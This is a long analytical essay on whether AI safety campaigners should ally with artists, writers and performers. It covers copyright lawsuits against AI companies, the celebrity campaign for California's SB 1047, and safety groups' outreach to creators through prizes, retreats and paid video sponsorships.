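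The lobbyist got the association meetings with more than a dozen congressional offices in under a year. One of its board members, a concept artist who has worked on several Marvel films, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI companies used artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation", and that fairness was essential to "a sustainable relationship between AI and copyright" (Ortiz, 2023).

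### Barnett's case against an alliance

Some people in AI safety saw an opportunity in the protests. They thought that if artists could win laws that slowed AI down, perhaps the artists' reasons didn't matter. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued against this later that December. He thought that campaigning for the artists' own policies would be a little dishonest and would probably backfire, though he didn't mind if safety advocates said that they also favoured delay, for other reasons.

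AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and if a law restricts only one of them, companies can still advance with the other two. The restriction also affects what kind of AI they build, and some kinds are easier to align than others. Someone worried about extinction should therefore care a lot about which parts of AI development slow down. Artists mostly don't share that worry, so Barnett expected the rules they want to slow the dangerous parts only by coincidence.

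He thought copyright rules could even make AI more dangerous. If companies could train only on public-domain works, a chatbot might resemble somebody from 95 years ago. More seriously, safety researchers could lose access to data they need, which they can now usually get unless it is private. A country that adopts poor regulations may also find them hard to replace.

The public-domain example was close to what the Concept Art Association was asking for, although the association meant models that make pictures, sound and film, not the language models that most worry AI safety researchers. The loss of safety data is easier to avoid, because a law can exempt research. The British government is considering such an exemption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

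A former organiser of climate protests replied that safety advocates should ask artists before assuming they would refuse to cooperate. They could show artists' groups a good proposal for governing AI, explain how it would help artists, and work with whichever groups agreed. The organiser also expected people who had lost their jobs to get laws passed whether or not safety advocates helped, but thought those laws would be worse without their help.

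Barnett made an exception for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. There might then be little else to do but side with vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed rules. He called this desperate but sensible, though he expected to have more time. His five-year window ends in December 2027. Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours fears a point of no return within 12–18 months, so anyone who shares her forecast could accept all of Barnett's reasoning and still join the artists.

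### Ellen's case for paying for lawsuits

In September 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, published a plan for AI safety funders to support creators in court. Creators had by then filed six class actions in the United States. Ellen argued that enforcing existing laws immediately was better than hoping for new ones in a year or two. Lobbyists can also water down a bill, whereas a company facing a lawsuit can only try not to lose. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that held back coal power by suing one plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Copyright suits could later serve as a template for suits over working conditions, product safety and pollution.

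Ellen thought the case was strongest in the European Union, where nobody had yet sued. EU copyright law allows an exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. But companies may not use it in ways that conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or harm the owner's legitimate interests. Ellen concluded that commercial AI training was already illegal there.

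Ellen also hoped to ease the quarrel with AI ethics researchers, who were already helping artists but had little money, and who resented how much AI safety had. He didn't expect the two sides ever to like each other, but thought that funding artists without conditions would make the quarrel less bitter. One reader who liked the plan doubted that a one-sided gesture would achieve much.

### Objections, and a coal plant

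Another reader warned that a lost case can set a precedent that leaves the law worse. Ellen agreed and wanted to prepare a European case more carefully. In a suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion, the artists' side had described the generated pictures as "mosaics", which was technically wrong.

Others worried that a nuisance lawsuit could annoy sympathetic insiders at AI companies while barely slowing the companies down. Ellen replied that good relations had so far helped the companies to grow, and that AI safety had little leverage to lose. The worry about losing goodwill has since weakened, because safety campaigners now publicly accuse Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, and a copyright suit would add little to the offence this causes.

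A supporter of a global pause raised a harder problem, that companies could satisfy artists by paying them royalties, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. The same reader doubted that any court case could get through its appeals in time. Ellen answered that the artists he knew wanted companies to ask their permission, not just pay them, and that treaties are even slower. Countries had taken from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

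One commenter defended the plan with an analogy. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a new coal plant. Nearby residents also object, because the plant will ruin their view and the builder lacks proper planning permission. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the residents but not help the climate. Even so, the environmental group would be foolish not to help them. A legal fight delays the builder and costs it money, other sites are hard to find, and the builder may give up.

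The analogy works only if other sites are hard to find. For an AI company, the equivalent of another site is a legal source of training data, and companies have turned out to have several.

The dispute resumed in 2024, when a critic of PauseAI's protests warned that a broad coalition might end up campaigning for policies that have little to do with extinction. Somebody replied that they had met the leader of an Australian voice actors' association, who shared many of their views, including on the need for a government institute to test AI. The critic remained extremely sceptical that allying with copyright lobbyists was any use by longtermist standards. Hardly anyone thinks that art generators could end the world, and big AI companies were already making deals with the largest copyright owners. Stricter rules would do the most harm to groups like EleutherAI, a non-profit that does safety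 research and depends on open datasets. Shared support for testing is a reason to talk to actors, but it doesn't address this criticism of copyright rules.

### What courts and governments have decided

The authors' biggest win so far also produced a ruling that AI companies like to quote. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its Claude models on pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an American exception that often protects copying for a new purpose, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial could set the damages, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* quotes one of Anthropic's lawyers as saying that training on books is fair use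 and that this "remains the law today". She overstates it, because one trial judge can't bind other courts. But the precedent objection has proved partly right, since other companies can now cite the fair use ruling even though the suit ended in a large settlement for the authors.

In June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the defendant in a case against Meta. But he warned that AI output could dilute the market for human writing enough to defeat a fair use defense in a better-argued case.

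The first federal appeals court to consider AI training ruled for the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, the database it meant to compete with. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) points out that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool found existing passages and wrote nothing new. Westlaw's owner sued in 2020, and ROSS had gone out of business by the time the owner won the appeal.

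The large cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are still undecided, and the US Justice Department has told the court that training can be fair use. Two disputes over song lyrics show how unpredictable the large cases are. According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, a judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" in October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the following month a judge threw out music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again. Film studios are also suing the image generator Midjourney. In *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*, Clough (2026) reports that a judge was inclined to let them argue that it encouraged users to make infringing pictures.

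Ellen's reading of the law suffered a setback in Europe on 3 November 2026, when Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI training is "freely permitted under the text and data mining exception". *AI And Copyright* (Hannes Snellman, 2026) explains that the company must have lawful access to the work and the owner must not have reserved the rights. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar also found that the limits Ellen had relied on did not change the result, though exceptional cases might still fail them.

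Szpunar was tougher on chatbots that fetch a news article and recognisably reuse its wording in an answer. He advised the court not to rule on training, because nobody had shown that Google trained on the publisher's articles. The court usually follows its advisers but doesn't have to.

Britain has settled little about AI and copyright. In late 2024 the government proposed letting companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, much the same arrangement that had angered ArtStation's users. Of the more than 10,000 people who answered its consultation, 3% supported this. In March 2026 the government dropped the plan as its preferred option but did not rule out some kind of exception. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensing, told Computer Weekly that the government was declining to decide. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee had to ask which minister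 was responsible for the subject, in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026).

### How copyright could slow AI down

A court order against a model would be the strongest brake. Four things would have to happen:

1. A court rules that training on the works was illegal.
2. It orders the company to withdraw the model, instead of only paying damages.
3. The company can't soon build an equally capable model from other material.
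4. Its competitors, including those abroad, face the same obstacle.

The first step failed in both Californian rulings on chatbots. As for the second, the owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs asked in October 2026 for an order to destroy copies of the lyrics, including any inside Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says such an order would be "a remarkable remedy". The authors' settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), but Claude stayed on the market.

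The third step looks even weaker. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them for training, and Alsup ruled that this was legal. One of Ellen's readers had raised this problem in 2023, citing research on a small Microsoft model trained largely on artificial textbooks. Ellen accepted that licensed textbooks might produce a fairly good chatbot but doubted it could match ChatGPT's range. The fourth step depends on foreign courts, and Szpunar examined whether EU law can protect anyone against training done outside the EU.

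The threat of damages came closer than any court order to stopping a leading AI company. Anthropic had faced a possible bill of hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than it could have paid, although the trial would have been about piracy and not about training as such. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025, when it put its annual revenue rate at over $5 billion. That was a serious sum at the time, up to 30% of a year's revenue, or about three and a half months' worth. By the end of July 2026, just after the settlement's final approval, the rate had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters's source, and the same sum was about 2.3% of a year's revenue, or eight days' worth. Revenue isn't profit, and $1.5 billion is still a lot of money, but the settlement clearly did not stop Anthropic from growing.

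Licence fees might slow companies down by making each model more expensive. The settlement pays about $3,000 a work. At that price, licences for all 7 million pirated books would cost $21 billion, roughly a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026. Ordinary licences would probably cost far less, because the $3,000 settled a piracy claim. Under Alsup's ruling, a company may not need a licence at all. If it could buy 7 million second-hand books at $10 each, it would spend $70 million before scanning, about as much as Anthropic was taking in every ten hours.

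Courts also disagree about whether owners can demand such fees. The Third Circuit counted the damage to a developing market in training licences against ROSS. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contrasts this with the two Californian judges, who thought lost licence fees shouldn't count when the use is transformative. If fees become compulsory, the richest companies will find them easiest to pay. The fees could reduce the number of companies racing to build superintelligence, but they would leave the leaders in the race and price out some of the researchers who study their models.

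Disclosure works more indirectly. A developer that must list the works it trained on can still train on them, but owners can use the list as evidence in court or in negotiations. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) argues that publishers can't enforce their rights without knowing whether and how companies have used their work. The Hungarian publisher had that problem. The EU's AI Act already requires a public summary of training content, though not a list of every work.

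In Britain, Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose in enough detail for creators to recognise their own work. It drew more than 10,000 signatures, and the government answered that it would look at best practice. But even a complete list helps an owner only if the law gives her a claim. Such a list is also of little use to safety researchers who want to know whether a model can hack into a company or resist its operators.

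The remaining difficulty is that lawsuits are slow. The authors' case against Anthropic took two years and ended without an appeal on training, while the ROSS case has taken six. By Barnett's reasoning, joining the artists makes most sense for people who expect very powerful AI soon, but a copyright suit is least likely to help them in time. Someone who expects a decade or more has time to wait for the courts, but also has time to campaign for better-designed rules.

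### Being paid or stopping superintelligence

Rights holders have run large campaigns of their own. In April 2024 the Artist Rights Alliance, an American musicians' group, published a letter from more than 200 artists, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder. They asked technology companies not to use AI to undermine or replace human artists, but said AI had great potential if used responsibly. That October Newton-Rex, who had resigned from an AI company over its use of copyrighted work, published a one-sentence statement against training AI on unlicensed creative work. More than 10,000 creators and performers signed it. He also runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data.

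The Human Artistry Campaign, which the Concept Art Association had joined early on, organised the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign in 2026. Over 700 people signed, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* quotes the campaign's warning that mass copying is "directly threatening America's AI superiority". AI safety campaigners who want to end the AI race would be unlikely to use that argument. Authors also protested against unlicensed training that year, with an empty book.

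Some signatories want more than payment. Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both "Stealing Isn't Innovation" and the call to prohibit superintelligence, and other performers have backed AI safety laws. But the copyright and safety demands are quite different, as the table shows.

| AI system | Under a law requiring licences | Under a ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence trained on unlicensed books | Illegal | Illegal |
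| Superintelligence trained only on licensed works | Legal | Illegal |
| Image generator trained on unlicensed art | Illegal | Legal |
| Licensed image generator that takes illustrators' commissions | Legal | Legal |

Only the first system breaks both laws, and its developer could satisfy the licensing law by paying.

Licensing could give copyright owners a reason to want AI companies to grow. The Concept Art Association asked for artists to be paid every time a model draws on their work, so they would earn more as people used the model more. The Danish rights organisation Koda is suing the AI music service Suno, but its head says in Music Week's *PRS For Music joins Koda in Danish legal action against Suno* that the industry already licenses music across many platforms and "AI is just the next use case". Suno has signed several licensing agreements while fighting other suits, and investors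 recently valued it at $5.4 billion. Artists who would refuse permission at any price are closer to AI safety campaigners, but record companies and publishers often control the rights and can agree to license the work.

A funder who pays for a lawsuit to slow AI down also can't count on the plaintiffs to keep fighting. More than 91% of the authors and publishers covered by the Anthropic settlement claimed their share. Only about 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Most writers had good reason to take $3,000 a book over years of uncertain litigation.

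## How artists, writers and performers were recruited

In September 2024, AI safety campaigners wanted artists to support a Californian bill on AI catastrophes. More than 125 Hollywood figures did so, although the bill did nothing about copyright, cloned voices or lost work. Safety groups have also tried to win over creative workers with a webinar, songwriting prizes and a retreat. Performers have set up an organisation with its own demands.

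### A bill about catastrophes

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, after attending "A.I. salons" where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster where academics could train socially useful models. Somebody struck a deal to include the cluster in the bill.

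The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) and The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* describe what developers of the largest models would have had to do:

- adopt safeguards, of their own choosing, to make it less likely that a model would cause or enable a disaster such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic
- share their safety plans with California's attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety
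- have a way to shut such a model down

The bill also protected whistleblowers at AI companies. It covered any large developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't escape it by moving its head office. The State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic won amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

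### Scripts, videos and an open letter

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 performers, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill that September. The Verge published the letter in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). The union mentioned disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure, but also deepfake pornography and the theft of its members' likenesses, neither of which the bill addressed. It was following 18 other AI bills at the time, mostly on digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to The Verge, the union had never before backed an AI bill that wasn't directly about its own industry.

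With two weeks left, the bill's sponsors appealed to individual creators and influencers. On their web page *Help spread the word!*, they asked for a short video, even 30 seconds long, calling on Newsom to sign. They offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on the video, and asked people to tell other influencers. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members, including Mark Ruffalo, Alyssa Milano and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, had posted their support by 24 September, though the offer of a script doesn't show that any of them used it.

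The open letter appeared that day, from a group that Variety calls "Artists for Safe AI". Its signatories included the directors Ava DuVernay and J.J. Abrams, the television producer Shonda Rhimes, and the actors Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Mark Hamill. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, also signed, as did the union's chief negotiator, its secretary-treasurer and 12 members of its national board. The signatories thanked Newsom for having just signed two bills on digital replicas, and told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone".

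The celebrities also cited a poll in which 77% of Californians approved of the bill, according to Deadline. When supporters and opponents agreed on the wording of a poll question, a smaller majority backed the bill, with 62% in favour and 25% against, Astral Codex Ten reports.

Accounts differ on how far the letter was the artists' own work. An anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the bill, said that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members. Both can be true, since Encode Justice could have recruited the signatories and let one of them write the letter. If Ball is right, the letter was much less spontaneous than the artists' protest on ArtStation.

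### Why performers signed

Performers had already fought their employers over AI. Actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, and the contract they won requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica and to pay the performer for it. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's negotiating team and national board, told The Verge, "We're the canaries in the coal mine." He said he wasn't afraid of AI but wanted guardrails on it. He also compared Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, to the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

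Others saw the bill mainly as a check on rich companies. Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* quotes Hamill's hope that technology "serves the people, not the other way around". The director Adam McKay asked Newsom to show that he "won't cave to Big Tech". In his video, the comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but he thought the billionaires running the industry were "causing real risks".

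Ball took attitudes like Conover's as proof that the movement had the wrong allies. He wrote that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI". Scott Alexander similarly thought the union's own letter could have come from people willing to back almost any law against AI, but he saw more specific interest in existential risk in the open letter.

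Ball's charge is only partly fair. Conover doubted the robot uprising but gave a reason for supporting this particular bill, and people can want companies to guard against cyberattacks and engineered viruses without believing in superintelligence. The actor Sean Astin, who had recently taken a master's degree in public administration, sent Newsom his own detailed letter arguing that SB 1047 was still needed because no other bill regulated the largest models. The go-between told The Verge that many signatories had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular provisions. The go-between may have been flattering them, but Astin at least had studied the bill closely enough to identify its main feature.

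Performers also had little to lose by supporting the bill. It didn't restrict their work, and they could back it without giving up their other bills. Gordon-Levitt did not appear to want AI stopped. His proposed motto for Silicon Valley was "Move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything."

Writers took part mainly as individuals. People who write for film and television, such as Rhimes and the director Judd Apatow, signed the letter. The Writers Guild of America also went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the contract that ended its strike limits how studios can use AI to write scripts. But the guild is not among the five labour organisations that the bill's sponsors named in a statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

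### The veto and what followed

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He said it addressed a real problem in the wrong way, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Astin had praised the bill for covering only those models. Alexander doubted that Newsom's objection was sincere, since the bill's critics had mostly wanted smaller developers left alone.

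When the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) announced the veto, it also said that he had signed 17 other AI bills in 30 days, including some on deepfakes and worker protection. According to the go-between, some of the celebrities had suspected even before the veto that Newsom signed the replica bills with such fanfare to make the public think he had done everything they wanted. Whether or not Newsom planned it, performers got much of what they had asked for on their own behalf, but he vetoed the bill that safety campaigners had sponsored.

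The signatories had seemed well placed to persuade Newsom. Many had supported him against the 2021 recall attempt, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. But Ron Conway, a technology investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to fight the recall and helped to organise the industry's support for Newsom. It is not publicly known whether either side's past support influenced his decision, or which side's counted for more. The letter did attract names, and by the time of the veto the sponsors counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters.

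After the veto, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that would add rules sought by unions, actors and AI ethics campaigners to SB 1047. Ball urged them to split the bill instead and pursue audits, whistleblower protections or transparency separately. He feared that an alliance with unions would turn a movement that mostly likes technology into an "anti-AI" one.

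Events in California were closer to what Ball had suggested. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which became California's law on public risk reports. The popular front formed later, through a separate effort, when SAG-AFTRA and many others endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

Some organisations had tried a simpler exchange while SB 1047 was still on Newsom's desk. In a joint letter of 19 September, available on the National Association of Voice Actors' website (NAVA (2024)), they asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. The bills had separate purposes, and nobody had to present one as being about the other. Newsom signed AB 2013.

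AI safety groups did not obviously return the favour. In March 2025 SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced that it was sponsoring AB 412, a bill to make developers more open about the copyrighted material they train on. The bill's co-sponsors were the Concept Art Association and the voice actors' association, and neither is an AI safety group. Politico later called the year disappointing for copyright protection in California. The president of the Animation Guild told lawmakers that Los Angeles was "bleeding out in front of my very eyes".

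### StakeOut.AI's united front

StakeOut.AI, a small AI safety non-profit, started its campaign with artists' own complaints about AI. It introduced itself to effective altruists after Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, with a plan to collect stories from people hurt by AI companies and take those stories to journalists, governments and the public. Its examples included artists replaced by AI trained on their work, women depicted in deepfake pornography, and parents afraid that AI would leave their children without work. It wanted to form a "united front" with content creators and with professional associations whose members were threatened by AI, and it held a webinar for Hollywood actors about the danger to their jobs and safety.

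The group argued that losing jobs to AI and losing the world to AI were stages of one process. OpenAI's stated aim was to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and systems that could do nearly every job might eventually replace humanity. This gives illustrators a reason to care about superintelligence, but their complaint is still different from the safety campaigners'.

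StakeOut.AI promised to say openly that it cared about several dangers, so that people who joined over deepfakes or job losses would not feel tricked when they heard about extinction. It also promised to give every audience the same message.

Its early results were modest. At the summit, Max Tegmark presented its scorecard of proposals for governing AI. The group also wrote to several American agencies, including the Copyright Office, circulated petitions and gave interviews. It said it was coordinating allies privately but couldn't disclose details, so that part of its work can't be judged. The achievements it listed didn't include an agreement with an artists' association or a change in the law.

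It also struggled to win over effective altruists. The founders had spoken one to one with more than 100 of them, and many were encouraging in private, but the founders gathered that grassroots campaigning had been close to taboo in the movement. They probably didn't help their case by telling readers of their announcement to stop reading if, among other things, they missed the days when only intellectual elites discussed AI safety. One commenter gave the project a "strong vote of no-confidence" and warned that rallying the public could backfire. Another asked what the group thought of a peaceful handover of the future to AI systems and digital humans, an idea many longtermists take seriously. One of the founders answered that he hadn't really thought about digital humans and that for now the aim was to protect biological ones.

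The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, later assembled the kind of broad alliance that StakeOut.AI had wanted.

### Prizes for songs

The Center for AI Safety, one of SB 1047's sponsors, approached artists again in 2026, this time for songs. On 17 September, the Center and HiiiWAV, an Oakland incubator for creative technology, invited musicians to write about life with AI. Suggested subjects ranged from falling in love with a chatbot to watching a machine learn your job. The prize fund was $25,000, and the finalists' songs were performed on 3 October with the rapper E-40's band. The judges were the rapper P-Lo, the producer Zeke Finn, Maya Carter and safety experts from the Center.

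The Center for AI Safety describes the winning songs as follows. (The three prizes add up to $24,000.)

| Prize | Song | Writers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | "The Bluebirds" | Sasha Allen | What humanity loses, creatively and environmentally, when machines take over making art |
| $6,000 | "Skin" | Meaghan Maples and Ian Kelly | Handing more and more of your life to AI until it reaches for your self |
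| $3,000 | "ADAI (After Artificial Intelligence)" | Maya Love Coppola | What happens when we build something we can no longer control |

Only the third-placed song is plainly about the danger the Center was founded to prevent. The biggest prize went to a folk song whose lyrics would suit an AI ethics campaigner or a striking illustrator equally well. "Skin" is closest to the principle against enfeeblement in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Center's experts helped to judge the contest, so they were evidently willing to reward songs about other people's concerns.

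That makes it hard to accuse the Center of telling musicians what to say, but it also makes the contest a doubtful way to spread the Center's own message. Bosko Kante, HiiiWAV's co-founder, said that a song, unlike a policy paper, "makes you feel it", and claimed that an audience that had never read an AI safety report understood "exactly what's at stake". He was promoting his own event, and nobody seems to have asked the audience what it had understood. People who heard "The Bluebirds" may well have gone home worried about art and the environment. Those are reasonable worries, but they wouldn't by themselves make anyone demand limits on superintelligence.

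### A retreat, and films

Three days after the final, the Center and an organisation called With Good Neighbors brought actors, online creators, philanthropists and entertainment executives to Los Angeles for the RenAIssance Retreat. The invitation-only event ran from 6 to 8 October and was about "cultural interventions for AI and technology". Shaina Zafar, who founded With Good Neighbors, spoke of a loss of agency as media, entertainment and technology companies consolidate. She said the guests were already committing money and building organisations.

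The announcement, published on the retreat's last day, named no guests and mentioned no film, pledge or policy they had agreed on. A private meeting can still lead to a screenplay or a donation years later. But the retreat applied the inside game to executives and celebrities instead of officials, and it gave ordinary creative workers no say. That same week, the Center supported Team Human, a campaign by online video creators for an international slowdown.

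Film-makers have also taken up such subjects themselves. Before he supported SB 1047, McKay directed *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore a comet heading for Earth. AI safety advocates admired it as a picture of their own situation, though Alexander wasn't sure that McKay had intended this. Shane Boris, a producer of the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, was also listed as a speaker on disappearing funding and insecure work in Hollywood at *Streaming Power, Creative Loss*, an event in Park City, Utah.

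### The Creators Coalition on AI

In December 2025, 18 people from film, television and media launched the Creators Coalition on AI. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) reports that it began with more than 500 signatories, including the director Daniel Kwan and the actress Natasha Lyonne. Actors and directors signed, but so did executives and members of film crews. The coalition has four priorities:

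1. transparency, consent and payment for content and data
2. protecting jobs and planning for change
3. safeguards against misuse and deepfakes
4. preserving human authorship

It hopes to coordinate common standards for the use of AI in entertainment, and says it isn't opposed to the technology. Gordon-Levitt, its best-known founder, said in a launch video that the threat came "not from generative AI as a technology" but from big AI companies' unethical business practices. He thought creators could win through public pressure, collective action, perhaps lawsuits and eventually laws. They needed to coordinate because Hollywood's companies were divided. The film studios' trade association had demanded that OpenAI curb the use of copyrighted characters in its video generator, Sora 2. Yet within a couple of months, Disney agreed to let Sora generate its characters and to invest $1 billion in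 OpenAI.

Gordon-Levitt, one of the coalition's 18 founders, has a personal link to AI safety. Astral Codex Ten calls him a long-time effective altruist and notes that he is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023. One founder's ties are weak evidence that a safety group is behind the coalition. None of the coalition's priorities mentions extinction, superintelligence or a pause, which a front for safety campaigners would probably include.

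More artists have signed up for their own causes than for SB 1047. The coalition started with over 500 names, and a month later the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign had more than 700, including Drescher, who had also signed the 2024 letter. PetaPixel reports that the campaign also ran full-page newspaper advertisements. The comparison favors the later campaigns, because the SB 1047 letter was public for only five days before the veto and AI had since become a much bigger subject.

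### Whose demands they supported

The table compares what each approach offered and asked of artists.

| Approach | Started by | Offered to artists | Asked of them | Whose demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 videos | The bill's sponsors | Scripts, talking points and feedback | A video for their followers | Safety campaigners' |
| SB 1047 open letter | Performers, probably with Encode Justice | A say in a law for everyone | Their names | Safety campaigners' |
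| Joint letter on two bills | Several organisations | Backing for a bill on training data | Backing for SB 1047 | Both sides' |
| StakeOut.AI | A safety group | Publicity for their complaints | Stories and signatures | Both sides' |
| Songwriting contest | A safety group and HiiiWAV | Up to $15,000 | An original song | The songwriter's choice |
| Los Angeles retreat | A safety group and With Good Neighbors | A private meeting | Ideas for cultural projects | Not public |
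| Creators Coalition on AI | People in film, television and media | A common organisation | Their names | Artists' own |

The SB 1047 letter gave safety campaigners the clearest help. Its signatories, who had already won two bills of their own, asked for a specific law with real limits on AI companies and said openly that it wasn't for artists. Such support can disappear once a bill fails, because its supporters have other priorities. SAG-AFTRA was sponsoring a copyright bill within six months.

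The joint letter on two bills is a more promising model for a lasting alliance. An organisation that wants training data disclosed and one that wants safety plans each know what they would gain, and neither has to adopt the other's beliefs. But a governor can still sign one bill and veto the other, as Newsom did. To prevent that, the allies would have to put both demands in one bill, as Economic Security Project Action did with its computing cluster. A single veto could then block both demands, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 blocked the cluster.

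Campaigners have little control over even a sympathetic celebrity such as Gordon-Levitt. He has supported SB 1047, a prohibition on superintelligence, the creators' coalition and the campaign against unlicensed training. At a dinner in September 2026, he made a remark that would delight many safety campaigners, saying that AI companies were behaving in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*).

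A month later the *New York Times* asked him about his greatest fear, in an interview about his new role as a United Nations advocate on digital technology. According to Artportal's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt azt mondja, ahelyett, hogy félnénk az AI-tól*, a Hungarian report of the interview, he objected to reducing the subject to a single fear. He accepted that the worry about extinction was legitimate but said he was more concerned that a few companies were betting on taking over the whole economy, which he thought would be totalitarian, and that they were training chatbots to make people love them. Ray (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*, quotes him advising the public to "be concerned about the people building" AI.

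## Paid creators, advertising and the charge of manufactured support

AI safety groups can reach larger audiences by paying established YouTube creators. ControlAI, a British AI safety non-profit, got just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid collaboration with another YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Together, the two videos got more than 400 times as many views as ControlAI's own channel.

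Sponsors paid to reach viewers who already trusted a creator, but the payment didn't secure the creator's agreement. Hank Green, who did the paid post on SciShow, told The Washington Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he also takes the opposite view seriously and has done an unsponsored interview with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

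Smaller creators are cheap to hire. On the funding platform Manifund, organisers asked for $55,000 to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos. They projected 11–14 million views at $3.90–5 per thousand, compared with their figure of $10–30 per thousand for traditional advertising. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch from Manifund's sister project Mox, claimed that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. Both sets of figures come from people promoting their own programmes.

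### The Frame Fellowship

Mox's idea became the Frame Fellowship, which brought 11 creators to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026. Manifund was one of its three presenters, and ControlAI was a partner. The fellows included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as job losses or extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts mostly about work, told The Washington Post that San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". Her TikTok audience is about 70% women and stretches from London to East Africa.

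Frame's organisers estimate that the fellows' work got over seven million views. They say 60% of the fellows later got funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. A second group of 14 fellows started in September. The Future of Life Institute also runs its own programme for creators, which has funded 30 projects and had a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

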